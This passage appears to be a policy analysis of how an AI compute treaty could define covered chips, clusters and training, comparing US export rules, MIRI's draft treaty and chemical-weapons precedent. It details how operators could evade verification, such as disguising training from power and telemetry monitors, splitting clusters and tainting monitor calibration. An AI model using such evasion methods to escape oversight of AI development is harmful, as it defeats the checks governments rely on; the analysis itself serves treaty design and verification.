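No number chosen today will suit a treaty for decades, so a party's certainty about what is covered depends on how the number can change. The United States proposed the control level for the 2006 formula in April 2005 to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 states that coordinate their export controls. The members agreed in December, and the American rule took effect the following April. US law also required the president to report to Congress 60 days before changing the level for certain countries. Companies that followed the process therefore had about a year to prepare. China is not a member, however, and rivals would probably negotiate more slowly over a number that limited their own computers.

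The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent, because it binds states that distrust one another. Its lists of chemicals can be changed through a simplified amendment procedure, and an approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the parties are notified. After the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England, the parties agreed in November 2019 to add agents of that type, and the additions took effect in June 2020.

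Long notice gives owners time to prepare, but it also gives them time to act before the new limit applies. This risk is greater when the current threshold is high. Suppose a treaty announced that its cluster threshold would fall from 16 H100s to 8 in 90 days. On MIRI's assumptions, an undeclared group of 16 could perform about 1.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations in that time, or 12% of a banned run. If the threshold were falling from 757 H100s, the largest undeclared group could complete a banned run in about 15 days, so it would have time for six before the change. A treaty with a low threshold can therefore give generous notice, while one with a high threshold may have to change it with almost no notice, as BIS did in November.

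### Leaving the definition to a technical body

The MIRI draft fixes the cluster threshold in its text but largely leaves the definition of an AI chip to a technical body that would help implement the treaty. This is a reasonable response to the history of MTOPS, because engineers can react to a new kind of chip much faster than a conference of governments can.

Nobody could learn from the treaty alone whether a borderline product was covered. Nvidia sells desktop machines for AI work that often perform within a factor of three of its data-centre chips. The technical body would probably class them as AI chips, but buyers could not be sure until it had ruled. A chip designer would have a worse problem, because it has to commit to a design years before the chip goes on sale.

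The cluster threshold could also change. The head of the inspectorate could lower it for 30 days without the executive council's approval, so an owner of ten H100s might have to declare them in March but not in April. Such reversals could be common because the United States and China could each block the council's approval.

Drafters could recover much of the lost certainty without taking the decision away from the engineers. The technical body could publish a list of covered chips by model name, so that most owners would only have to check a chip's label. It could also give designers binding rulings on planned specifications within a fixed time, and guarantee those rulings for a set number of years. The treaty would also need a default for chips on which the body could not agree. By withholding agreement, a government could obstruct a rival's new product if undecided chips were covered,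 or protect its own if they were exempt.

### Evidence that would settle the matter

The November rule combines an exact number with several vague terms, so it will soon provide a useful test of which affects operators more. Data-centre operators have to judge who ultimately owns a customer, whether access is "indirect", and whether their sites count as linked. If operators trust the number, many should keep renting up to about 750 H100s to Chinese customers. If they refuse even customers who want 50, the vague terms probably matter more than the threshold. Researchers would have to account for operators who drop Chinese customers for political reasons or because a bank insists. BIS is taking public comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster has already advised companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds sites together.

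Evidence on numerical definitions will take longer to gather. The most informative facts would be whether the 2023 chip thresholds last longer than it takes to design a chip and build a data centre around it, and whether the government issues more letters like the one on the H20.

Neither source would show how governments read a treaty, but governments could test this before signing one. Officials in several countries could independently classify the same hundred chips, sites and training jobs under each draft definition. Drafters could then count the disagreements, and repeat the exercise a year later with new products to see which definition's disagreements had increased most.

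## Can another state check what is covered

A government can know exactly which of its own machines a treaty covers even when other governments cannot confirm it. Their inspectors would have to observe different things depending on whether the treaty defines covered compute by specification or by end use.

| Test | What inspectors must establish | How they could check | How long a finding lasts |
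|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The model and number of chips | Factory and sales records, serial numbers, laboratory tests of samples | The model, for the life of the chip; the number, until somebody moves chips |
| Cluster | Also where the chips are and how they are connected | Site visits, cameras, inspection of cables and network settings | Until somebody moves chips or changes the network, perhaps within hours |
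| Purpose | What work the chips are running | Reading code, re-running declared work, sensors on chips or power supplies | Possibly only seconds |

### Counting chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to check chips with existing technology. Each state declares the data centres that hold its AI chips. Inspectors visit them, compare the chips' identifiers with a registry, and install cameras to confirm that no chips leave. Scher and Thiergart expect a registry and a physical count to be feasible within a year, given the political will. They assume that a government might spend billions of dollars getting around the treaty.

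Inspectors could not rely on the machines' own software to list their chips, because the operator controls it. They would probably check a random sample by hand. If 250 of the 5,000 chips at a site were missing, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of the missing chips. If only 17 were missing, which is enough for a covered cluster under the MIRI draft, inspectors would have to check about 800 for the same chance.

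New chips are easier to track than old ones. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories that make AI chips, so inspectors could register each chip there and follow it to its data centre. Inspectors could also check a chip's location by having it reply to signals from servers in known places, because the reply time would limit how far away it could be. The chip would sign each reply with a secret key stored in its hardware. Anyone who extracted the key could answer from a different machine, and Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could protect their keys against a determined government. They estimated in 2024 that secure enough chips were at least two years away.

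A specification test covers single chips, so it is hard to check that a state has declared all of them. Inspectors can count the chips at a declared site, but they cannot search every office in a country for an undeclared H100. They would have to rely on sales records, which have gaps. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the 4.5 million chips that Epoch AI has not linked to a company, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

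### Finding clusters and checking their links

A cluster test lets inspectors ignore single chips, but they still have to know where the other chips are. A chip's owner is easier to identify than the building it is in. Epoch AI has traced most frontier AI chips to companies but has located only 15% of them, though it searched only for the largest sites.

Koopmanschap and Barten divide treaty enforcement into tracking new chips, finding hidden ones and controlling known ones. They conclude that, as thresholds fall, finding hidden chips will be the first of these tasks to become impossible. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that looks out of place on a small building. One with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. A satellite-image classifier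 they cite recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and none of the smaller ones. They caution that their 10,000 figure rests on this single analysis, and that a government might hide a data centre of up to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

Their review covers only AI accelerators, so it leaves open whether inspectors could find gaming cards pooled for training. It also sets aside legal and sovereignty objections and does not examine how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Its more hopeful conclusion, that inspectors can control the sites they know about, therefore assumes governments have already let them in, and it relies on cutting off a site's power as a last resort.

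At a known site, inspectors can examine the cables and switches that connect the machines. Scher and Thiergart favour dividing large sites into pods of, for example, 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow links to everything else. A pod could still serve a chatbot, because sending text takes very little bandwidth. Training one model across several pods usually requires them to exchange gradients, the calculated corrections to the model's parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, one exchange is 200 gigabytes. That would take 64 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, the bandwidth limit in the MIRI draft, whereas a large training run normally completes a step every second or so.

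These limits would also restrict permitted work, since images and video take far more data than text. Developers are also learning to exchange gradients less often, so drafters would have to tighten the limits over time.

Some of the links exist only in software. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which discusses similar caps on connected chips, describes verification as confirming that both physical and logical limits are in force. Neither check would reveal a run that a developer had split into small tasks, each within the cap.

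### When the state is the end user

Export-control officials rarely see chips in use, but domestic law lets them demand a private firm's records and question its staff. Under a compute treaty, the operator of a suspect data centre may be a ministry, an army laboratory or a company that takes instructions from one of them. The files that would show the purpose of the work then belong to the government under suspicion, which can classify them or forbid its staff to discuss them. No foreign court can force it to hand them over.

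US regulators have met a milder form of this problem. In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make the most advanced chips, even if they could not determine what the chips were for. Earlier controls generally applied only to people who knew they were contributing to a forbidden use, such as a missile programme. BIS explained that China's military-civil fusion policy made restricted uses harder to identify, "thereby diminishing the effect of these existing controls".

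The passage is about chip-making, not the sale of AI chips, and BIS wrote it to justify a wider control. Still, BIS stopped relying on proof of end use even though it could question the Americans involved. It switched to a specification test based on the kind of chip the factory made. Treaty inspectors would have less power over witnesses than BIS has.

The same rule advised companies to obtain proof of the ultimate end use in some transactions, such as a certificate, for which BIS supplied a template. The equivalent under a treaty would be a declaration signed by the government whose conduct was in doubt.

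Inspectors could have one advantage over BIS. If the treaty admitted them to data centres, they could examine the work itself.

### Observing the work

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into confirming that declared work is what the operator claims and confirming that no undeclared work takes place. They identify six sources of evidence: security features built into chips, devices that tap the network between chips, sensors that record signals such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think each could eventually be enough on its own to verify compliance. The human sources need little new technology, but they depend on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are to their government.

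Baker and colleagues expect the technical sources to remain open to circumvention until researchers make substantial progress. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* likewise found in 2026 that on-chip metering and cryptographic proof of training did not yet meet the standard governments would need. Baker and colleagues consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so their qualified optimism does not extend to a cluster of 17 chips.

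The most direct method is to let inspectors read the code running on the chips. This needs no research, as Scher and Thiergart point out, but it could expose some of the most sensitive information a government has.

Partial re-running would expose less. The operator records everything needed to repeat a training run, including the data, the settings, the random numbers and copies of the model saved along the way. Inspectors pick a few segments of the run and repeat each one from its starting copy in a data centre that both sides trust. If the result matches the next saved copy, the segment is genuine, and the centre only needs to report the match. Scher and Thiergart estimate that the method is one to five years from use. The main obstacle is the trusted centre, because each side would worry that the other had tampered with the centre's chips.

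A match shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors would also have to account for the rest of the site's capacity, and even an honest operator's account can have large gaps, because chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations when the chips performed 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. An operator who falsely blamed a gap of that size on repeated calculations could hide 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, five times the MIRI draft's limit on training.

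Kimpson, Baker and Graham found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) that electricity use is a weak check on total compute. The energy that an operation takes depends on the number format, the values being multiplied and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. An operator can run the declared work with less energy and use the savings for hidden work, so that the meter shows the total expected from the declared work alone. On Nvidia A100 chips, the researchers found a schedule that hid work equal to at least 41% of the machine's declared capacity. In the worst case, they could not rule out 116% from the readings. This can exceed 100% because hidden work can use a faster number format. With the strictest extra checks, such as re-running the declared work under the same operating conditions, the upper limit on hidden work fell to 5.9%.

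Even 5.9% of a large site is a lot of computing. The table shows how long an operator would need to complete a banned training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations using the hidden share. These times assume that the A100 results hold for H100s, that each H100 performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, and that all the hidden capacity can go to training.

| H100s at the site | 41% hidden | 5.9% hidden |
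|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 28 days | 196 days |
| 5,000 | 6 days | 39 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 2 days |

At the largest sites, inspectors would have to account for almost every operation, or else recognise training while it was happening.

### Telling training from other work

In inference, a chip only runs data forward through a model. In training, it also works backward to calculate how each parameter should change, and updates the parameters. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text.

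Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether the sensors built into Nvidia chips can reveal that a chip is being used for training. Once a second, they recorded nine measurements, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs of training, inference and unrelated work on nine GPU models. A classifier based on these data was 98.2% accurate at telling whether a chip was training. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and improved the classifier in response. In the last round, they used knowledge of how the classifier worked to design the disguises, and it detected only 43–87% of the training under disguises that were new to it. The method also requires readings that the operator cannot falsify, which would take additional tamper-resistant hardware.

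Inspectors can avoid that requirement by using their own sensor. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were not in its training data. They also tested four ways to disguise training, each with a classifier trained on the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of them. The fourth mixed inference with brief updates to a small set of parameters, and the classifier caught it 48–88% of the time. They raised this to at least 98% by adding a rule that detects the dip in power during an update. But they designed the rule for this disguise, so an unfamiliar one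 might still succeed.

Scher and Thiergart suggested the opposite approach, which is to learn what permitted work looks like and flag everything else. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tested this on one H200 running a small language model. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, some only five seconds long, with a median delay of three seconds. Because a GPU can switch between inference and training this quickly, inspectors who see only inference at one time cannot assume that it will run only inference later.

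Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, separate monitors on 5,000 chips would raise about 570 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would need a way to combine their alarms before investigating.

The more serious weakness is that inspectors have to record the permitted work on the operator's own chips. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training to the recordings that set the alarm level. The monitor then missed one kind of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. A state that hosted the recording session would have the opportunity to do the same.

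Probes on individual chips would probably also require a permanent inspection team. A single meter on a building's power supply would be much less intrusive. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results, so the building's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham simulated this pattern in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026). Their detector caught at least 96% of undisguised runs within five minutes and gave false alarms in 1% of the five-minute periods without a large run.

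The most effective disguise tested varied the amount of work in each step, which hid training in up to 73% of five-minute periods. Over a whole day, the detector still caught at least 87% of these runs. In small-scale experiments, the disguise also required 93–267% more computation to train a model equally well. The detection rates come entirely from simulated data, and any other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

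The extra time and computation needed to disguise a run might not deter a government. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a banned run take over 100 times as long, although they think weaker measures can be useful in combination. The power-meter disguise multiplies the computation needed by less than four. Gargiulo and Kulp's disguises cut training speed by 28–69%, so a run would take at most about three times as long. A state would probably worry more about getting caught, but nobody has yet measured the chance of that at a real data centre with thousands of chips.

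### The recommender-system exemption

If a treaty copied the exemption for commercial recommender systems in BIS's November 2026 rule, none of these classifiers could check it, because they only distinguish training from inference and other work. They could not distinguish an online retailer training a recommender from one training a language model. Kimpson's method could in principle learn the electrical pattern of one approved recommender, but inspectors would need a new recording whenever the company changed its system substantially. No sensor can detect whether a system is commercial, because that depends on the customer's business.

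Re-running in the trusted data centre could settle more of the question, since it could confirm the model's design and training data. But that data would include the retailer's customer records, and inspectors would have to repeat the check often because the same chips could switch to running a language model within seconds.

BIS can leave these checks to data-centre operators because the operators risk losing access to American chips, but a treaty could not count on that incentive when an operator's government wanted the forbidden model. Limiting the number of chips that any exempt customer could use would be safer, and inspectors could at least partly check that limit without knowing what the customer was training.

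### Purpose as grounds for a challenge inspection

Supporters of a purpose test can accept most of these difficulties and still want the test in the treaty. Inspectors may be unable to tell what compute is used for on routine visits, but a ban on certain uses gives other parties a legal reason to demand a closer look, called a challenge inspection, when information from elsewhere leads them to suspect a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for challenge inspections, and so do six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed.

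Scher and colleagues include challenge inspections among the ways to locate undeclared chips, and a specification or cluster test is enough to justify those inspections. A purpose test matters at declared sites where the count is correct. Suppose an engineer at a data centre with 5,000 registered H100s reports that the chips, supposedly serving a chatbot, are training a banned model. If the treaty only requires the state to declare the chips, the state has complied, and inspectors have no grounds to ask what the chips are doing.

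The operator could stop the run before inspectors arrived, so inspectors would have to look for what the run left behind, such as saved copies of the model, job records and power meter readings. The treaty would therefore need to require operators to keep these records for a fixed period. If any were missing, inspectors could prove a breach without knowing what the chips had been doing.

The state might also refuse the inspection. Baker and colleagues note that other parties could presume a violation if it did, as in nuclear non-proliferation, and that a treaty could make refusal itself a breach. The state would then gain much less from controlling the evidence. But a government with a legitimate military secret at the site would also want to refuse, and a rival could request an inspection to learn that secret. If inspectors could re-run the disputed work in a trusted data centre that reported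 only whether the work was banned, an innocent government would have less reason to refuse.

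## Which definition is hardest to evade

An owner can escape a treaty by hiding hardware or work that the definition covers (*concealment*) or by keeping it outside the definition (*lawful avoidance*). When a state refuses a challenge inspection, other parties will suspect it of concealment.

Someone who sells H100s to a forbidden buyer is concealing them rather than evading the definition, because any sensible definition would include an H100. *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, September 2026) describes sales of restricted chips to China. If the sellers had no licence, they broke the rules as written, and a better-drafted chip entry would not have stopped them. The same is true of the silicon that TSMC made for another customer and that ended up in Huawei's AI processors. The remedies for concealment are registries, inspections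 and penalties.

How an owner can lawfully avoid a definition depends on its wording. Drafters can compare definitions by how much an owner has to give up to stay outside them.

### Chips built to the limits

The best evidence on specification tests comes from chips that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. To stay outside the October 2022 entry, Nvidia kept the arithmetic at full speed and slowed the links between chips. Its A800, released in late 2022, was an A100 (the H100's predecessor) with a link speed of 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The H800, released in 2023, was an H100 with its link speed cut from 900 gigabytes per second to 400. When BIS removed the transfer rate from its test in October 2023, both chips fell into the upper tier.

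Nvidia then built the H20 to the new limits. Because the entry no longer limited link speed, the H20 could keep the H100's full 900 gigabytes per second. It also has faster memory than the H100, and more of it (96 gigabytes against 80). Nvidia instead cut the arithmetic speed by about 85% and kept the silicon area the same, which also lowered the performance density.

Both times, Nvidia reduced what the rule measured and kept nearly everything else, but the effect on buyers differed greatly. Developers who bought H800s lost a little over half the link speed and none of the 16-bit arithmetic, while those who bought H20s needed almost seven chips to match the peak arithmetic of one H100. The H20 was still attractive for running finished models, because memory often limits their speed.

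The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how much a developer could do with the H800. In December 2024 it reported that it had trained its DeepSeek-V3 model on 2,048 of them, using about 2.79 million chip-hours:

2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours, or 57 days

The run used 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, three times the MIRI draft's limit on training. At the speed MIRI assumes for an H100, the same chips would have finished in 17 days, so DeepSeek got less than a third of that speed from them. The slower links may explain part of the difference, but DeepSeek's figures do not isolate their effect, and its engineers wrote their software to compensate for the slower links.

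DeepSeek also used more than the 2,048 chips. Its figures leave out earlier research and experiments, and some American officials suspect that it had chips it could not lawfully buy. If they are right, DeepSeek practiced concealment as well as avoidance.

The 2022 cluster control would not have covered this cluster either, because reaching the control's limit takes about 3,000 chips of this speed. The cluster's combined TPP is about 32 million, so a limit of 12 million TPP on all AI chips would have covered it. To match that total with H20s, DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 chips.

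DeepSeek trained the model on chips it already had, more than a year after the United States stopped sales of the H800 to China. An export control applies when goods move, so buyers can avoid a new one by stocking up early. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as a reason for bringing in the October 2022 rules so quickly, writing that with six months' notice, Chinese buyers could have stockpiled parts for future supercomputers. Stockpiling would not help owners avoid a treaty that applied to installed chips, provided its definition included the chips they had bought.

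### Linking uncontrolled computers

Buyers can also defeat a limit on single machines without the manufacturer's help, by linking several together. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, examined the limit on computer exports to countries such as China, Russia and India, which the president set at 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000. By then people had already linked readily available computers, none of which needed a licence, into clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS.

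GAO gave two clusters as examples, one at Clemson University in South Carolina and one at a research centre in India. Another Indian facility advertised a system of linked workstations despite being on a US list of suspected weapons buyers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security". Officials at Los Alamos told the auditors that people in China and India knew how to build clusters. Running them was harder, because staff had to do by hand much of the scheduling and data handling that a manufacturer's software would have automated.

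The Commerce Department's technical committee had examined three replacements for MTOPS. All three still rated individual computers, and GAO concluded that none would solve the clustering problem. GAO also listed nine other ideas from experts but did not assess whether they would work. It later reported that, following its advice, a panel of experts met in 2004 and agreed on adjusted peak performance, which BIS adopted two years later. The new formula rated a machine's arithmetic more sensibly, but it did not stop buyers from linking machines below the limit. The Defense Department did not act on a second GAO recommendation, to determine what countermeasures the United States needed against clusters of unlicensed computers.

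Meanwhile, the government raised the limit to 85,000 MTOPS in early 2001, partly because buyers could reach that level anyway by clustering personal computers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports a further increase to 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002, almost seven times the level of 17 months earlier.

Unlike the computers of 2000, AI accelerators are made in only a few factories. Somebody who avoids a chip threshold by linking smaller parts still needs accelerators, so a treaty could close this gap at the factories as well as at the data centre. The performance density rule already partly closes it.

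### False declarations, changes of use and rented chips

People can evade an end-use-based definition by misdescribing their work, choosing when to change it, or choosing where to do it, but not by slowing their chips.

A user who lies about a forbidden use is normally concealing it, since the definition still covers that use. But US catch-all clauses require a licence only if the exporter knows of the forbidden use, so a buyer who lies convincingly takes the seller outside the clause. A treaty can avoid this problem by covering hardware according to its actual use. A lie would then not change what is covered, although it could still be unclear whether the deceived government had broken its obligations.

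A rule that applies only at the moment of sale can miss changes of use after delivery, so BIS's November 2026 remote-access rule also covers later changes of customer. Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also omits the exemption US regulations often give to foreign-made products with only a small share of American parts, so a covered chip stays covered when it is built into a foreign server.

Until that rule took effect, renting was lawful avoidance on a large scale. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that BIS was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. The practice had drawn attention after the Chinese company Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model.

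Broader chip thresholds would not have prevented this, because the rented chips already met the specification test. An H100 is in the same tier in Malaysia as in Shanghai. The gap was in the obligation, which applied to shipping the chips but not to selling time on them. The Bureau of Industry and Security had begun to address this before November with its January 2026 policy on H200-class chips, which requires buyers in China to screen remote users.

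A treaty that made each state responsible for the chips on its territory would automatically cover rented chips, whatever the customer's nationality, but developers could still rent from states that had not joined. The United States faces the same problem with countries that do not enforce its rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security has said that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and that possible consequences include import restrictions, tighter chip licensing, and export bans on the companies involved.

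Treaty parties could refuse to sell chips to non-members, but many non-members already have some. A purpose test is useful here, unlike the other two. If each state had to stop its own companies and citizens from training banned models anywhere, renting chips abroad would not make the training legal for them, even where the treaty's inspectors could not go.

### Splitting a cluster

An owner can avoid a cluster test by dividing the chips among separate sites. The table shows how easy this is at two thresholds, for an owner with computing power equal to 2,048 H100s, about the size of DeepSeek's cluster. It uses MIRI's assumption that the chips run at half their peak 8-bit speed.

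| Threshold | Largest group outside the definition | Sites needed | Time for one site to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000,000 TPP | 757 H100s | 3 | about 15 days |
| 16 H100-equivalents | 16 H100s | 128 | about 2 years |

At the higher threshold, dividing the compute among three sites hardly hurts the owner, because each site can carry out a run on its own that MIRI would ban. At the lower threshold, no single site can do much, so the owner has to connect them to gain anything.

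Joining sites that are each below the threshold normally brings them back under the definition, because both the American rule and the MIRI draft count sites that work together as one. An owner who keeps the sites separate avoids the definition lawfully, but one who secretly trains a single model across them is concealing a covered cluster.

### MIRI's analysis of distributed training

MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, a summary published in April 2026, examines that second owner. It considers a form of distributed training in which many small groups of chips each process a different part of the training data and exchange their corrections to the model over the internet.

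The draft treaty's condition on joint workloads had banned this from the start, but inspectors would have struggled to prove a breach. If they found one group of 16 H100s, the owner could say it was an ordinary small server, unconnected to anything else. Finding a hundred such groups would not prove a breach unless inspectors could also show that the groups were linked.

To estimate how much an evader could achieve, a MIRI researcher reviewed published work on distributed training and built a simulator. It models the efficiency of large networks of small sites and extrapolates from published experiments to predict how good a model such a network could train. The simulations go well beyond the scale of any real experiment, and MIRI had not yet released the full study when it published the summary.

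MIRI's remedy was the draft's limit of 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Newer chips tend to have more memory for the same arithmetic speed, so the memory limit is stricter for them than the computing capacity limit. An H200 has 141 gigabytes, so an owner could keep nine outside the definition instead of 16.

With fewer chips allowed at each site, a secret network needs more sites. MIRI estimates that the lower limit would force an evader to use five times as many sites and would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model.

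The number of sites matters more than the extra cost, since doubling the price might not deter a government that was prepared to spend billions, as Scher and Thiergart assume. Each additional site is another chance of discovery. For example, if other states had a 1 in 10,000 chance of noticing any given site during a run, independently of the rest, they would miss every site in a network of 10,000 about 37% of the time, and in a network of 50,000 less than 1% of the time. Real chances would not be independent, and the first discovery might not expose the rest, so these figures overstate how well inspectors would do.

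The memory limit also makes a breach easier to prove. A site with 12 H200s was lawful under the old definition unless inspectors could show it was connected to a network. Under the new one, its owner breaches the treaty by failing to declare it, and inspectors only need to count the chips. Drafters can therefore use the definition to make concealment somewhat harder, but not to prevent it.

MIRI considers a successful secret network highly unlikely once the treaty's other measures are taken into account. States would start by tracking down most existing chips, which would leave few to hide. Tens of thousands of sites would need technicians for installation and maintenance, and any technician could report the operation under the treaty's whistleblower protections. Challenge inspections might also find evidence linking one site to others. But the argument depends heavily on the initial search,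 and Koopmanschap and Barten expect roughly a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

MIRI's summary describes the limit as applying to high-bandwidth memory, but the proposed treaty text says "accelerator memory". The treaty's wording is harder to evade, because a manufacturer could avoid a limit on high-bandwidth memory alone by fitting another kind.

### Forty halls of chatbots

The three tests give different results for a hypothetical company that runs chatbots on 20,000 chips. Each chip has a TPP of 2,300 and a performance density of 2.9, which makes it slightly slower than the H20. The company keeps the chips in 40 halls in different towns, 500 to a hall.

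20,000 × 2,300 = 46,000,000 TPP, or about 2,900 H100-equivalents

500 × 2,300 = 1,150,000 TPP, or about 73 H100-equivalents per hall

The chips are outside both tiers of the US entry for the same reasons as the H20. This remains true under the current rule, which kept the October 2023 thresholds, regardless of how many chips the company owns.

However, the company or its supplier has to prove the figures. In April, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) revised but kept its presumption about advanced processors, so a fabricator without figures from a trusted designer might have to treat these chips as upper-tier despite their specifications. A treaty that adopted the US thresholds without the presumption would lose this protection against false data sheets.

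The table assumes that a treaty applies the two cluster thresholds to all AI chips and that its purpose test concerns training AI models.

| Situation | Specification test (US entry) | Purpose test | Cluster test, above 16 H100-equivalents | Cluster test, above 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One separate hall runs chatbots | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Not covered |
| All 40 halls, linked, run chatbots | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
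| One separate hall begins training | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| All 40 halls, linked, begin training one model | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |

An ordinary chatbot company would probably link its halls so that a busy hall could pass queries to an idle one. Eleven linked halls would be enough to exceed 12 million TPP. To stay outside that definition, the company could run the halls somewhat less efficiently as four unconnected groups of ten. Each group would have about 726 H100-equivalents and could complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 16 days.

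Under MIRI's assumptions, the 40 halls would need only four days to finish the run, or somewhat longer in practice because of the distances between them. The purpose test would begin to apply on the first of those days. Inspectors with no earlier reason to visit would have to learn of the change, get to 40 towns and establish what the chips were doing before the run ended. Under the cluster test at 16, the halls would already be on the register, with inspectors working in them.

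To stay under the lower cluster threshold, the company would have to spread its chips over many more sites. The limit on computing capacity allows 110 of these chips per site, so the company would need 182 sites instead of 40. If each chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, as the H20 does, the memory limit allows only 13 per site, and the company would need 1,539 sites. This fictional company's chips have a lot of memory for their arithmetic speed, so the memory limit affects the company even more than it affects the evader in MIRI's study.

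### The cost of closing each gap

Drafters could lower the TPP threshold for data-centre chips from 2,400 to 2,300 so that the specification test includes the 40 halls, but the manufacturer could respond with a chip at 2,200. Even a large reduction would do little to stop a determined buyer. If the threshold fell to 1,600, a buyer who wanted 46 million TPP would need about 28,750 chips just below it, 50% more than the roughly 19,200 needed just below 2,400.

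Each reduction in the threshold also covers more ordinary hardware. Nvidia's RTX 4080, a gaming card one step below the RTX 4090, has a TPP of about 3,100. Lowering the general threshold from 4,800 to 2,300 would cover it and many other gaming cards. Drafters could apply the lower threshold only to chips meant for data centres, but the rule would then depend on how manufacturers describe their products. The American experience with MTOPS suggests that governments abandon a limit once it inconveniences enough harmless buyers.

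The purpose test does not cover the halls until training begins. Drafters could widen the clause from "training" to "training or running" AI models, the activities that worried BIS in November 2026. The wider clause would cover the chatbot company from the start, but also the hospital that reads X-rays on one H100 and every business that runs a small model on its own server. These innocent users would far outnumber the developers the treaty was meant for. To exclude such users, drafters would need to add a minimum size, which would make the definition close to a cluster test.

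Keeping the clause on training and requiring notice before large runs would burden harmless users much less. But it would expose those behind a secret run to penalties without making the run any harder to carry out.

The main way to evade the cluster test is to divide chips among small sites, and MIRI's memory limit closed much of that gap. But the limit also burdens owners of ordinary servers with a lot of memory. A server with eight AMD MI325X chips has a combined TPP of about 166,000, well under the limit of 253,440, but its 2,048 gigabytes of memory make it a covered cluster. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes and would not be covered. A hospital choosing between the two would therefore have a reason unrelated to safety to buy the H200s.

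A low cluster threshold that applies to all AI chips is the hardest of these definitions to avoid lawfully. It still covers owners who use slower chips, if they have enough of them, and owners who promise to run only chatbots. Owners can lawfully split their chips among tiny sites, but each site would then be too weak to matter. The threshold is also a lighter burden than the alternatives, because owners who declare their chips can go on using them.

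Lowering the chip threshold leaves less room for lawful avoidance but gives inspectors smaller sites to look for. At a threshold of 757 H100s, a company could lawfully complete a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations on 700 chips and would have no reason to hide them. At a threshold of 16, it would have to hide them, and it could scatter them over sites that inspectors have little chance of finding.

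## Combining the tests in one treaty

Drafters can combine the tests so that each fills a gap in another. The best precedent is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans weapons according to their purpose but bases routine inspections on lists of chemicals and on quantities. The convention entered into force in 1997 and has 193 parties, according to MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*.

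### Purpose and lists in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Many poisons have ordinary uses. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War, is now used to make plastics. Governments would not have accepted a complete ban on such chemicals, and a ban on a fixed list of weapons would have left chemists free to invent new ones. The drafters therefore defined a chemical weapon mainly by intention. Any toxic chemical, or ingredient for one, is a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine, research or protection against chemical attack, and the types and quantities held are consistent with that purpose. Lawyers call this definition the *general purpose criterion*.

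The condition on quantities gives inspectors something to measure. A government might hold a few grams of sarin to test gas masks, but it could not plausibly claim to need 50 tonnes for that.

Inspectors could not examine the purpose of every toxic chemical, so the convention also has three lists, called schedules, for routine checks. Schedule 1 contains agents with few peaceful uses, including sarin and mustard gas, and a state may hold at most one tonne of these in total. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry uses more widely, and a plant's duties depend on how much of them it handles in a year.

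| Chemicals | Example | State must declare the plant above | Routine inspections possible above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, most toxic chemicals | Amiton, a former pesticide | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
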